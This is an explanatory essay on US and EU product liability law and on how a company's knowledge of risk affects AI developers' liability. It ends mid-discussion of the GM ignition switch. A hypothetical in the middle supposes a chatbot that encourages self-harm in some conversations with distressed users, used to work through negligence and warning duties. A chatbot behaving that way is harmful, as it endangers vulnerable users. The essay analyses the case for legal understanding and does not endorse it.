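# Knowledge of Risk in Product Liability: AI Companies and Their Executives

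## Product liability in brief, and the kinds of knowledge the law distinguishes

Product liability law lets people hurt by a product claim money from the companies that made or sold it. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, so the details vary by state. Many cases depend on what the company knew about the danger before anyone got hurt. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face these suits too, and their position is unusual because the people suing them quote the companies' own published safety tests and public warnings about their technology.

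### Who sues whom, and for what

The plaintiff is the person who sues, usually the buyer or user of the product but sometimes a bystander or the family of someone who died. The defendant can be the manufacturer, the shop, or another business in the chain between them.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a risk the defendant knew of or should have known of. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury for which the law gives a remedy. Knowledge matters to breach because nobody can take care against a danger that nobody could have discovered. The Service's *Products Liability* (2014) gives the example of *Ford Motor Co. v. Bartholomew*, in which a woman was severely injured when her car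 rolled backwards because the transmission could appear to be in "Park" without having fully engaged. She produced evidence that Ford knew of the defect and had changed the part in later models, and the jury found for her.

Strict product liability is liability for a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. The Supreme Court of California established it in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and struck the user's forehead. The court reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries, regardless of fault, because the injured people could not protect themselves. Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose "Restatements" of the law many courts follow, endorsed a similar rule. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter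 of an open law textbook, reprints that rule. It applies even if the seller "has exercised all possible care", so under that wording the company's knowledge does not matter.

In practice, the test for liability depends on the kind of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes a particular unit differ from its design. In *Colon v. BIC USA*, a child suffered severe burns while playing with a disposable lighter, and the court let the claim go forward because a jury could conclude that this lighter "was a lemon" with a loose safety latch. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a danger present in every unit. In *Young v. Pollock Engineering Group*, a machine with no barrier guard injured a factory worker's hand, and his employer was able to add one after the accident. Failure to warn means selling a product without adequate notice of a risk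 the maker knew or should have known about. In *Carruth v. Pittway*, a smoke detector's pamphlet mentioned the danger of mounting it in "dead air space", where smoke circulates poorly, but in small print among many other warnings over seven pages. The court thought a jury could find that inadequate.

Courts still apply strict liability to manufacturing defects. For design and warning defects, many now apply something close to negligence, often while still calling it strict liability, as the Congressional Research Service observed in 2014 and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) repeats in a discussion of AI. The Restatement (Third) of 1998 makes knowledge relevant again by defining design and warning defects in terms of the "foreseeable" risks that a better design or warning would have reduced. This matters for software because everyone who uses a given version of an AI model gets the same model,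 so a plaintiff can seldom point to a defective unit and will mostly have to challenge the design or the warnings. *Law Proofing the Future* describes liability without proof of fault as a viable proposal for AI, and private insurance as a more efficient one.

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover losses such as medical bills and lost earnings. They also cover pain and suffering, though it is harder to put a dollar figure on. In exceptional cases, a court adds punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter similar conduct. A common ground for punitive damages is conscious disregard, which means knowing of a probable danger to others and deliberately failing to avoid it.

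### From unknowable risk to intent

Lawyers have several terms for what a company knew. The table lists them from lowest to highest, with examples from an imaginary company that sells batteries for electric bicycles.

| State of knowledge | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowable risk | Nobody could have discovered the danger at the time of sale | The battery gives off a harmful vapour that no instrument can yet detect |
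| Constructive knowledge | The company did not know, but a reasonable maker would have found out | An ordinary overcharging test would have revealed a fire hazard, and the company never thought to run one |
| Recklessness | The company knows of a substantial, unjustified risk and goes ahead | Engineers report that a cheaper cell may well catch fire, and managers ship it anyway |
| Wilful blindness | The company believes a fact probably exists and deliberately avoids confirmation | The chief engineer is fairly sure the cell ignites, and cancels the test so that no result will exist |
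| Actual knowledge | The company in fact knows | Managers read the test result: the cell ignites |
| Intent | The company wants the harm, or knows it is practically certain | A manager rigs a battery to burn down a rival's warehouse |

Constructive knowledge, meaning what someone ought to have known, can be a demanding standard. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on legal responsibility for AI, cites authority that treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would reveal, and argues that a prudent AI developer must understand how its models fail. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), a pensions case, depended on the difference between constructive and actual knowledge. Intel's plan administrators had disclosed their investments on a website, and records showed that an employee, Christopher Sulyma, had visited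 it repeatedly. He testified that he did not remember reviewing the disclosures. The deadline for his suit depended on when he had "actual knowledge", and the justices held unanimously that this required him to have in fact become aware of the information, not merely to have had access to it. By the same reasoning, an executive who receives a test report and never opens it lacks actual knowledge of its contents, although a jury need not believe an executive who claims not to have opened it.

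The leading American decision on wilful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company called Pentalpha copied everything except the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. It chose a fryer sold in Hong Kong, which had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its version infringed any patent, but did not tell him that the design was a copy, and he missed SEB's patent. When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it could not have knowingly encouraged infringement of a patent it had never heard of.

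The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the defendant must personally have thought it highly probable that the fact was true, and must have taken deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, described this as a stricter standard than recklessness, where the defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligence, where the defendant should have known of such a risk but did not. He rejected the lower court's standard of "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" because it required neither belief in a high probability nor any active effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost, because Alito could think of no reason for its chief executive to withhold information from the lawyer except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

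So a company that cancels a test because it expects a bad result may well be wilfully blind, but one that never thought of running the test is not, however careless it was. For an AI developer, the closest parallel would be cancelling a safety evaluation (a test of a model for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour) because staff already believed they knew what it would show.

Justice Kennedy dissented. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, because a person can think a fact highly probable and still honestly conclude that it is false. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because a jury can usually infer actual knowledge from the same evasive conduct. That second point seems right in practice, since a cancelled test is damaging evidence of either willful blindness or actual knowledge.

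It is less clear how far *Global-Tech* reaches. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), it was the first time the Supreme Court had applied this criminal-law doctrine in a civil patent case. The decision interprets a federal patent statute, so a state court hearing an injury claim may borrow the test but is not bound by it. The threshold also varies by statute. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), about pharmacies that allegedly overcharged public health programmes, "deliberate ignorance" required awareness of only a substantial risk that a statement was false, along with deliberate avoidance of the truth. The Court added that what counts is what the defendant believed when it acted, not what it came to think later or what other people might reasonably have believed.

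Recklessness is the least settled of the terms. The Restatement defines it as conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm, but Rapp complains in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have never interpreted the key elements of that definition consistently. The ranking in *Global-Tech* works well for a plain fact, such as whether a patent exists, but a product hazard is usually a matter of probability. If a company's tests show that one battery in ten thousand will ignite, the company has actual knowledge of the risk, and selling the battery without a warning may also be reckless. Because the two categories overlap, much of the argument in such a case will be about how large and how well understood the risk was.

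Intent seldom arises in product cases. Under the Restatement (Third)'s general definition, which *Intentional Torts* (2006) reviews, a person intends a harm if they act with the purpose of causing it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. Any company that sells millions of cars can be certain that some buyers will die in them. Under the Restatement's commentary, the company does not thereby intend those deaths, because substantial certainty applies only to harm to a particular victim or a small group in one place.

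### What each stage of a lawsuit settles about knowledge

A suit begins with a complaint, which gives the plaintiff's unproven account of what happened and what the defendant did. Federal rules allow a plaintiff to allege knowledge "generally", which is necessary when the proof is in the company's files, but since *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) the complaint must also contain enough facts to make the allegation plausible. State courts have their own rules, but the stages of a suit are broadly similar.

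The company often responds with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and, in the words of one federal order on Justia, a legal database, does not "evaluate the plaintiff's likelihood of success". A judge who denies the motion has therefore not found that the company knew anything. This distinction is easy to miss in news reports, and most AI cases are at an early stage. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court denied such a motion and let negligence and product-liability claims about algorithmic design proceed. At that stage, it was still only an allegation that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, knew of a danger.

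The next stage is discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Most evidence of knowledge emerges at this stage, including emails, test results, and minutes of meetings where someone raised the problem. Much of it stays private. According to guidance for journalists on U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, they have no right to attend the sworn interviews, and the material the parties exchange is not part of the trial record.

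After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because no factual dispute requires one. The dispute is often about what someone knew. Sulyma's case got past this stage because he testified that he had been unaware of the investments, even though records showed his visits to the website. A company's executives can likewise testify that they were unaware of a risk. The plaintiff can respond with circumstantial evidence, which the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in his case lists among the usual ways to prove actual knowledge.

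A jury, or a judge sitting alone, decides what the company knew only if the case goes to trial. For the plaintiff to win, they must find the plaintiff's account more likely than not to be true, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. The overwhelming majority of suits end before trial, many of them in settlements whose terms and evidence the public never sees, so for a great many products no court has ever made a finding about the maker's knowledge.

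An appeal court decides which level of knowledge a claim requires and whether the evidence could support the finding made at trial, without hearing the witnesses again. In *Global-Tech* the justices replaced the legal test but kept the verdict, because a jury applying the right test could have reached it on the same evidence. Justice Kennedy would have sent the case back for a lower court to read the trial transcript of more than 1,000 pages. In the pharmacy case the Court threw out rulings in the companies' favour but did not find that they had known their claims were false.

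### What executives' knowledge can change

Suppose the battery company's chief executive read the test result and shipped the batteries anyway. That knowledge can help make the company liable through imputation, the rule that treats an employee's knowledge as the company's. Often the plaintiff will not need to prove what the executive knew, because an engineer also knew or because a reasonable manufacturer would have discovered the risk. For a manufacturing defect, the company can be liable even if nobody knew about it.

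Knowledge of a risk can raise what the company pays. Compensatory damages depend on the size of the loss, regardless of what anyone knew, but punitive damages can depend on state of mind. In some states, they depend on the state of mind of a managing agent, an employee with real authority over corporate policy, so a chief executive's knowledge can matter much more than a junior engineer's.

A chief executive's personal liability is separate from the company's. Under the participation rule, officers are liable only for wrongs they directed, authorised or took part in. Knowing about the danger is therefore generally not enough, but ordering the shipment may be.

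Finally, the same knowledge can be grounds for legal action by people other than the injured buyer. Prosecutors may charge the executive with a crime, and shareholders may sue over losses the ignored warning caused to the company or to their investment.

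## What a company must have known, claim by claim

Someone hurt by a product usually brings several claims at once, and the claims differ in what the company must have known. A company can therefore win on one claim and lose on another, even though what its staff knew is the same for both.

### From manufacturing defects to fraud

A manufacturing defect claim doesn't require the company to have known of any risk. Under the Restatement (Third), reprinted by Open Casebook, a bottler has to pay if a soda bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, "even though all possible care was exercised".

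For design defects, courts disagree about whether knowledge matters. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm" and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Because the risks need only be foreseeable, constructive knowledge is enough, but the plaintiff must also identify a reasonable alternative. Most states require an alternative design in ordinary cases, but not all states follow the Restatement. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to adopt it in *Tincher v. Omega Flex*.

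California's rule comes from an accident on a building site in Santa Cruz in 1970. Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a large machine with forks like a forklift's. He was raising lumber on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. His co-workers shouted at him to jump, and as he scrambled away a piece of lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had a seat belt, a roll bar and stabilising arms. The maker blamed his inexperience, and the jury found for the maker. In the California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the justices reversed because the trial judge had given the jury too narrow a definition of a defect. They set out two tests, and a plaintiff can win on either:

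- Under the consumer-expectation test, the plaintiff shows that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use.
- Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers. The jury considers how grave and how likely the danger was, and whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had.

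Neither test depends on what the company knew. The jury judges the design with hindsight, so a maker that took every reasonable precaution can still lose. But the consumer-expectation test is harder to apply to new technology. The court quoted the law professor John Wade's point that consumers often do not know what to expect because they have no idea how safe a product could be.

Even under strict liability, a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the seller knew or should have known. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) makes a seller liable despite "all possible care", but its official comment j requires a warning about a hidden danger only if the seller knows of it or should know of it "by the application of reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has since superseded section 402A but keeps a similar limit.

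California adopted this limit in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician, said that he had contracted lung disease from working near asbestos insulation at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard between 1941 and 1976. The manufacturers wanted to show that even leading scientists could not have known of the danger at the concentrations the products gave off. Justice Panelli asked, "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" and the majority of the California Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturers could present this evidence.

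Panelli insisted that strict liability for failure to warn differs from negligence. The plaintiff must show that the risk was known or knowable in light of the best scientific knowledge generally accepted at the time. If the plaintiff shows this, it does not matter whether the company had a sensible reason for not warning. His example was a manufacturer whose own tests contradict the findings of other scientists. The manufacturer might act reasonably in not warning, and so not be negligent, but it would still be strictly liable if the scientific community knew of the danger.

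Justice Mosk, who wrote separately, thought this was often "a distinction without a substantial difference", since either theory requires actual or constructive knowledge. He seems right about most cases, but the distinction matters when a company knew of a risk and reasonably judged it too small or too uncertain to mention. An AI developer could easily face that situation when deciding which evaluation results deserve a warning.

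Justice Broussard agreed with the majority but stressed that its ruling covers only warnings, and that a plaintiff who relies solely on the consumer-expectation test can still win even if nobody could have known about the danger. He cited the case of a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from the ordinary use of a tampon. The manufacturer had asked the judge to tell the jury that the company had no duty to warn of unknowable dangers. The judge refused, and the appeal court found no error.

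Knowledge that arrives after the sale can create a new duty. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third), which Henderson, Patterson and colleagues (1997), in *Restatement Third, Torts*, reprint with commentary, a seller is liable for not warning later if a reasonable seller would have done so. That is the case if:

- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk;
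- it can reach them with a warning they can act on; and
- the risk is serious enough to justify the cost.

The maker of a lathe that has been resold three times may not know who owns it. A company that runs an online chatbot can reach its users much more easily, because it has their accounts and can put a notice on their screens.

To prove fraudulent concealment, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company actually knew an important fact, that it hid the fact or kept silent when it had a duty to speak, that it meant to mislead, and that the plaintiff relied on the false impression. Some courts may accept wilful blindness in place of actual knowledge, but carelessness is never enough, even if the company should have known of the hazard.

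The table compares these requirements, with ordinary negligence added.

| Claim | What the company must have known | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | Nothing | Nobody |
| Design defect, consumer-expectation test | Nothing | Nobody |
| Design defect, California's risk-benefit test | Nothing, because the jury uses hindsight | Nobody, but the company must justify the design |
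| Design defect, Restatement (Third) | A foreseeable risk | Plaintiff |
| Negligence | A risk it knew of or should have known of | Plaintiff |
| Failure to warn | A risk known or knowable at the time of sale | Plaintiff in California; in New Jersey the company must disprove it |
| Failure to warn after sale | A substantial risk it knows of or should know of by then | Plaintiff |
| Fraudulent concealment | The hidden fact itself (actual knowledge) | Plaintiff |

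### An expert's knowledge, and a duty to test

Half of these claims depend on what the company should have known. Courts judge that by what an expert in the company's field would know, rather than an ordinary business.

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. At the end of a workday he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. He died before the trial, and his widow took over his suit. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, applied Texas law and upheld the verdict against six manufacturers.

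A doctor in England had described a case of asbestosis in 1924, in someone who had spent twenty years weaving asbestos textiles, and American reports of the disease in insulation workers went back to 1934. During Borel's career, no manufacturer warned the workers or tested how its products affected them. Judge Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer must keep up with the science about its product, and that the law presumes it knows what that science has found. It must also test the product in proportion to the danger, and may not wait for others to report a danger first. The jury had found only four of the six companies negligent, and none grossly negligent, but it found all six strictly liable.

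One published study was reassuring. In 1945 researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 per cent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty years or more to show. The researchers also cautioned that steady exposure to heavy dust would have produced many more cases. An expert would have noticed that most of the men had not worked long enough for the disease to show, so a company with an expert's duties could not safely have relied on the study's conclusion. A safety evaluation that used only short conversations would have the same weakness if a chatbot's harmful behaviour tended to appear in long ones.

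### Risks that nobody could have discovered

A company that tests properly can still miss a danger that is undetectable with the science of the day. New Jersey's highest court gave different answers, two years apart, on whether such a company is liable for failing to warn.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases and the families of workers who had died sued the manufacturers. Some of the exposure may have dated back to the 1930s. The manufacturers argued that American doctors did not recognise until the 1960s that insulation products were hazardous, because they thought the danger was confined to the much dustier textile mills. The plaintiffs disputed this, but the New Jersey Supreme Court assumed it was true and ruled that it was no defence. Justice Pashman wrote that strict liability is about the product, which can be unsafe whether or not anyone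 could have known it. He acknowledged that treating the manufacturers as if they had known was a legal fiction that really served to make their knowledge irrelevant.

The first of Pashman's three policy reasons was that the price of a product should include the cost of the injuries it causes. The manufacturers objected that nobody can price a hazard nobody has thought of, so insurance premiums would rise for everyone. Pashman saw some truth in this, but preferred spreading the cost that way to leaving the whole loss with the people who fell ill.

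He also argued that what science can discover at a given time depends partly on how much industry spends on research. If ignorance is a defence, a company may benefit from skimping on safety research. He expected trials over what was knowable to be slow, expensive and confusing, with historians of science speculating about what was feasible in a particular year.

The argument about research seems especially strong for AI. Outsiders often cannot test a model before its release, so what anyone could know about it at launch depends largely on how much the developer chose to spend on research.

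Critics attacked *Beshada* for requiring the impossible, and the New Jersey Supreme Court soon retreated in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and her teeth came in grey. The manufacturer, Lederle, disputed that she had taken its drug and said that the side effect was unknown at the time. The court held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers it knew of or should have known of. Justice Schreiber wrote that telling people a product may have some unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances rather than overruling it.

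In *Feldman*, the court still required drug manufacturers to prove that the information was not reasonably available, because a manufacturer is the expert and often does its own testing. The court also defined constructive knowledge broadly. If a substantial number of doctors or consumers complain about a side effect, the company has enough information that it must warn, even before a formal study confirms the link.

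Lederle's own letters greatly weakened its defence. In November 1962 it wrote to the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, proposing a label warning about tooth discoloration for all its drugs of this type. The regulator replied that there was almost no clinical evidence about Declomycin, and Lederle sold that drug without the warning until December 1963. The trial judge had considered only what Lederle knew in 1960, when the child first took the drug. The justices thought this was a mistake, because she kept taking it for three years and there was overwhelming evidence that Lederle actually knew of the danger by the end of 1962. They ordered a new trial. The same reasoning would make it risky for an AI company to defend a chatbot solely on what the company knew at launch, when people keep using the chatbot for months or years afterwards.

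*Beshada* still applies to asbestos. In *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc.* (2020), a case about asbestos parts in boilers and other equipment, the majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court again treated manufacturers as knowing the danger. For other products, *Anderson* described *Feldman*'s approach as the majority view among the states. In practice the two rules differ less than they seem to, because a company with a duty to test can rarely show that a danger was undiscoverable.

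### The chatbot and the testers' report

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that a court would treat as a product, though American courts have not settled that question. The chatbot has 1 million conversations a year with distressed users, and testers report that it encourages self-harm in 1 of every 5,000 of them. One failure in 100 leads to serious injury, and each injury costs $5 million. A safeguard that would prevent these failures costs $2 million a year, and the company decides against it.

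Judge Learned Hand suggested a way to think about such decisions in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Under the Hand formula, it is negligent to omit a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

For the chatbot, the expected harm in a year is:

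- 1,000,000 conversations × 1/5,000 = 200 failures
- 200 failures × 1/100 = 2 serious injuries
- 2 injuries × $5 million = $10 million

The company was negligent to omit the safeguard, because at $2 million it would be worth buying even if it prevented only slightly more than a fifth of the injuries.

The company's lawyers would probably attack the estimate of the share of failures that lead to injury, which is the least certain figure. If that share were below 1 in 500, the safeguard would cost more than the expected harm. They might also argue that the safeguard could itself do harm, because a more cautious chatbot would turn away distressed people whom it could have helped. That argument is legitimate under the formula, and under *Barker* a jury may also consider a safer design's drawbacks for consumers. Juries seldom do the arithmetic, but they have to weigh the same considerations.

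The P in the formula is the risk that a reasonable company would have expected beforehand. A company that had the testers' report can hardly dispute that risk. If it had no report, the plaintiff has to show that proper testing would have revealed the problem, which depends on the number of tests. Simulating 1,000 conversations with distressed users would have given the company only an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 95 per cent for 15,000 conversations. Since the danger includes suicide and software can run simulated conversations in bulk, a plaintiff could argue from *Borel* that 1,000 was too few. Once the chatbot is in use, it fails about four times a week, so complaints may start to arrive.

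A manufacturing defect claim fails with or without the report, because every user gets the same model. California's two design tests do not require the report either, although it would be excellent evidence of how dangerous the chatbot was. An ordinary user surely expects a chatbot not to encourage self-harm, but the company might answer with Wade's point that people do not yet know what to expect from such a product.

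In a negligence claim or a design claim under the Restatement (Third), the report settles whether the risk was foreseeable, leaving the parties to argue about the safeguard. Without the report, the plaintiff needs experts to testify about what a careful developer would have tested. The plaintiff may well win, but the case is slower, more expensive and easier to lose.

Against a failure-to-warn claim, the company might argue that the risk was too small to mention. By the testers' figures, 1 conversation in 500,000 ends in serious injury. But *Borel* relies on an earlier case, *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, about a polio vaccine that gave polio to about one person in a million. The court still required a warning, because the injury was so grave that people were entitled to decide for themselves whether to take the risk. The chatbot's rate is twice as high, and it applies to each conversation,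 so someone who confides in the chatbot every night runs a much larger risk. Without the testers' report, the plaintiff would have to show that the risk was knowable, except in New Jersey, where the company would have to show that it was not.

It is harder for the plaintiff to show that a warning would have changed anything. New Jersey courts presume that a worker who gets an adequate warning will follow it, according to the official summary of *Whelan*, but the company can rebut that presumption. A warning seems more likely to have made an insulation worker put on a mask than to have made someone in despair close the chat window.

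If the report arrives only after launch, the company can have a duty to warn existing users from that day. Someone injured earlier would have to argue that the company should already have known about the risk.

Fraudulent concealment is the only claim for which the plaintiff needs the report or something like it. The plaintiff would also need evidence of deception, for example that the company told parents its tests had found no such behaviour. For most of the other claims, having the report means the plaintiff doesn't have to argue about what a reasonable developer would have discovered, though the report may matter more for punitive damages.

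### The European alternative

A company's knowledge matters much less under European law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier ones. It counts software as a product, which is still an open question in American courts. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice of the Directive's publication, recital 13 of the Directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

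The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but need not prove what the company knew. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles California's consumer-expectation test. The court also considers the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

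Knowledge matters only to what lawyers call the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. Because the standard is objective, the company cannot rely on its executives' ignorance of the problem. If they knew about it, the defence fails, because their knowledge shows that the defect could be discovered.

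This is close to *Feldman*, where the company also had to prove that it could not have known. But the Directive extends the relevant period beyond launch to the whole time the product is within the manufacturer's control, which includes any time the manufacturer can still supply updates. An AI developer that updates its chatbot every few weeks therefore cannot rely on the state of scientific knowledge at launch. It also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose later if an update, or the lack of one needed for safety, caused the defect.

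Member states may remove the development-risk defence. They can keep existing laws that do so if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. New laws removing the defence must be proportionate, serve the public interest and cover only specific categories of product. A state that removed the defence for AI systems would in effect adopt the rule in *Beshada*.

The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to get evidence, which matters because most European courts have nothing as broad as American discovery. Once claimants have presented enough to make their claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product did not meet a mandatory safety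 requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

Another presumption seems well suited to AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

In the chatbot example, an injured European user could ask for the testers' report and use it to prove that the chatbot was defective, without having to prove who had read it. If the company withheld the report, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. The development-risk defence would probably fail even if the company had never commissioned tests, because 15,000 simulated conversations would very likely have exposed the problem.

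The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the position of JPMorgan's customers, who bear the losses the bank's AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money.

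A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims over harm from AI, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that his colleagues disagree about whether to do so.

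Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law, and it is unclear how many of the 27 will be ready. An individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, someone injured by a new chatbot may have to rely on the existing national rules until the legislature acts.

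## Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so to decide what it knew, a court has to start with what its employees knew. This is harder for a large manufacturer than for a firm of three people, because the engineer who saw a part fail, the lawyer who read the accident report and the manager who approved the sale may never have met.

### When an employee's knowledge is the company's

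The rule that imputes an employee's knowledge to the company comes from agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf and under their control. Under the standard wording in section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which a federal appeals court has quoted, a company has notice of a fact that an employee "knows or has reason to know" if the fact is material to the employee's duties. If a test engineer at the battery company sees a cell ignite, the company has notice of the fire. If a payroll clerk hears about the fire over lunch, the company probably does not have notice, because product hazards are not part of the clerk's job.

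The engineer's knowledge can count as the company's even if the engineer told no one. An old treatise, Chest of Books' *Liability Of Principal To Third Parties*, explains this by a presumption that agents report whatever they have a duty to report. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) finds the traditional explanations incomplete. DeMott, a law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, argues that agents tend to keep quiet about facts they think the principal would rather not know. If their silence protected the company, managers would have reason to encourage it.

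In one of her examples, an art collector's agent sells a painting as a Vermeer, knowing that it is a forgery. The collector honestly believes it is genuine, but imputation still makes her liable to the buyer for fraud because she chose to sell through him.

The main exception covers an agent who is working against the principal. If a rival bribes an engineer to hide a fault, the engineer's knowledge of it does not count as the company's, because nobody could expect him to report his own disloyalty. Under section 5.04 of the same Restatement, this exception applies only if the agent acts solely for his own purposes or another person's, and even then it cannot be used against an outsider who dealt with the company in good faith. An engineer who hides a bad result so that the product can launch on time is still acting for the company, even if he harms it, so his knowledge counts as the company's.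 Another exception covers facts that the agent has a legal duty to someone else to keep secret.

### Adding together what different people know

Sometimes no single employee knows enough. The best-known case on this is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques for less than $10,000 each and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount, but the bank did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within their jobs. Under that instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule.

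The bank argued that the jury could then convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The appeal court rejected this argument, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into small components and cannot plead innocence by saying that nobody put them together.

The facts did not really test that reasoning. One teller testified that her head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". On that evidence, one employee had all the knowledge attributed to the bank. The jury nevertheless acquitted Murphy and another head teller of aiding the offence. The judge also treated intent separately from knowledge. To find that the bank had acted wilfully, jurors had to find either that an employee had done so or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to the reporting rules.

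Later courts have generally refused to infer fraudulent intent by combining what several employees innocently knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington set aside a verdict that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims for payment while hiding conflicts of interest, because the instructions had let jurors find guilty knowledge by adding together facts that different employees held innocently. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a securities fraud case, the Fifth Circuit considered the state of mind of the officials who made or approved a statement, rather than the combined knowledge of the staff.

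Suppose a chatbot company's spokesman tells parents that tests never found the chatbot encouraging self-harm, and he believes it. A tester at the company knows that they did, but doesn't know what the spokesman said. Between them they know that the statement is false, but neither has lied. DeMott's art dealer, by contrast, both knew the truth and lied about it.

An executive who deliberately keeps the company's spokesmen ignorant to protect it has the guilty intent personally, so there is no need to combine what different employees knew. The refusal to combine their knowledge protects companies whose departments simply fail to talk to each other, and for fraud that seems right.

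Dividing knowledge among employees gives a company little protection in a negligence or failure-to-warn claim. A reasonable company would have passed the pieces to someone who could combine them, so the company should have known of the risk even if a court declines to find that it did. In a negligence suit, the bank's excuse that it was only careless about communication would be close to an admission of negligence.

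### The General Motors ignition switch

For more than a decade, General Motors (GM) failed to connect two facts about the Chevrolet Cobalt and several of its other small cars. The ignition switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could shut off the engine, and shutting off the engine disabled the airbags.

Some GM engineers understood the second fact by August 2001, according to the Second Circuit's *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016). The engineer in charge of the switch knew the first from the supplier's tests, which kept showing that the switch turned with less force than GM's specification required. In 2002 he approved it anyway, writing that he was "tired of the switch from hell". Customers began reporting stalls almost at once.

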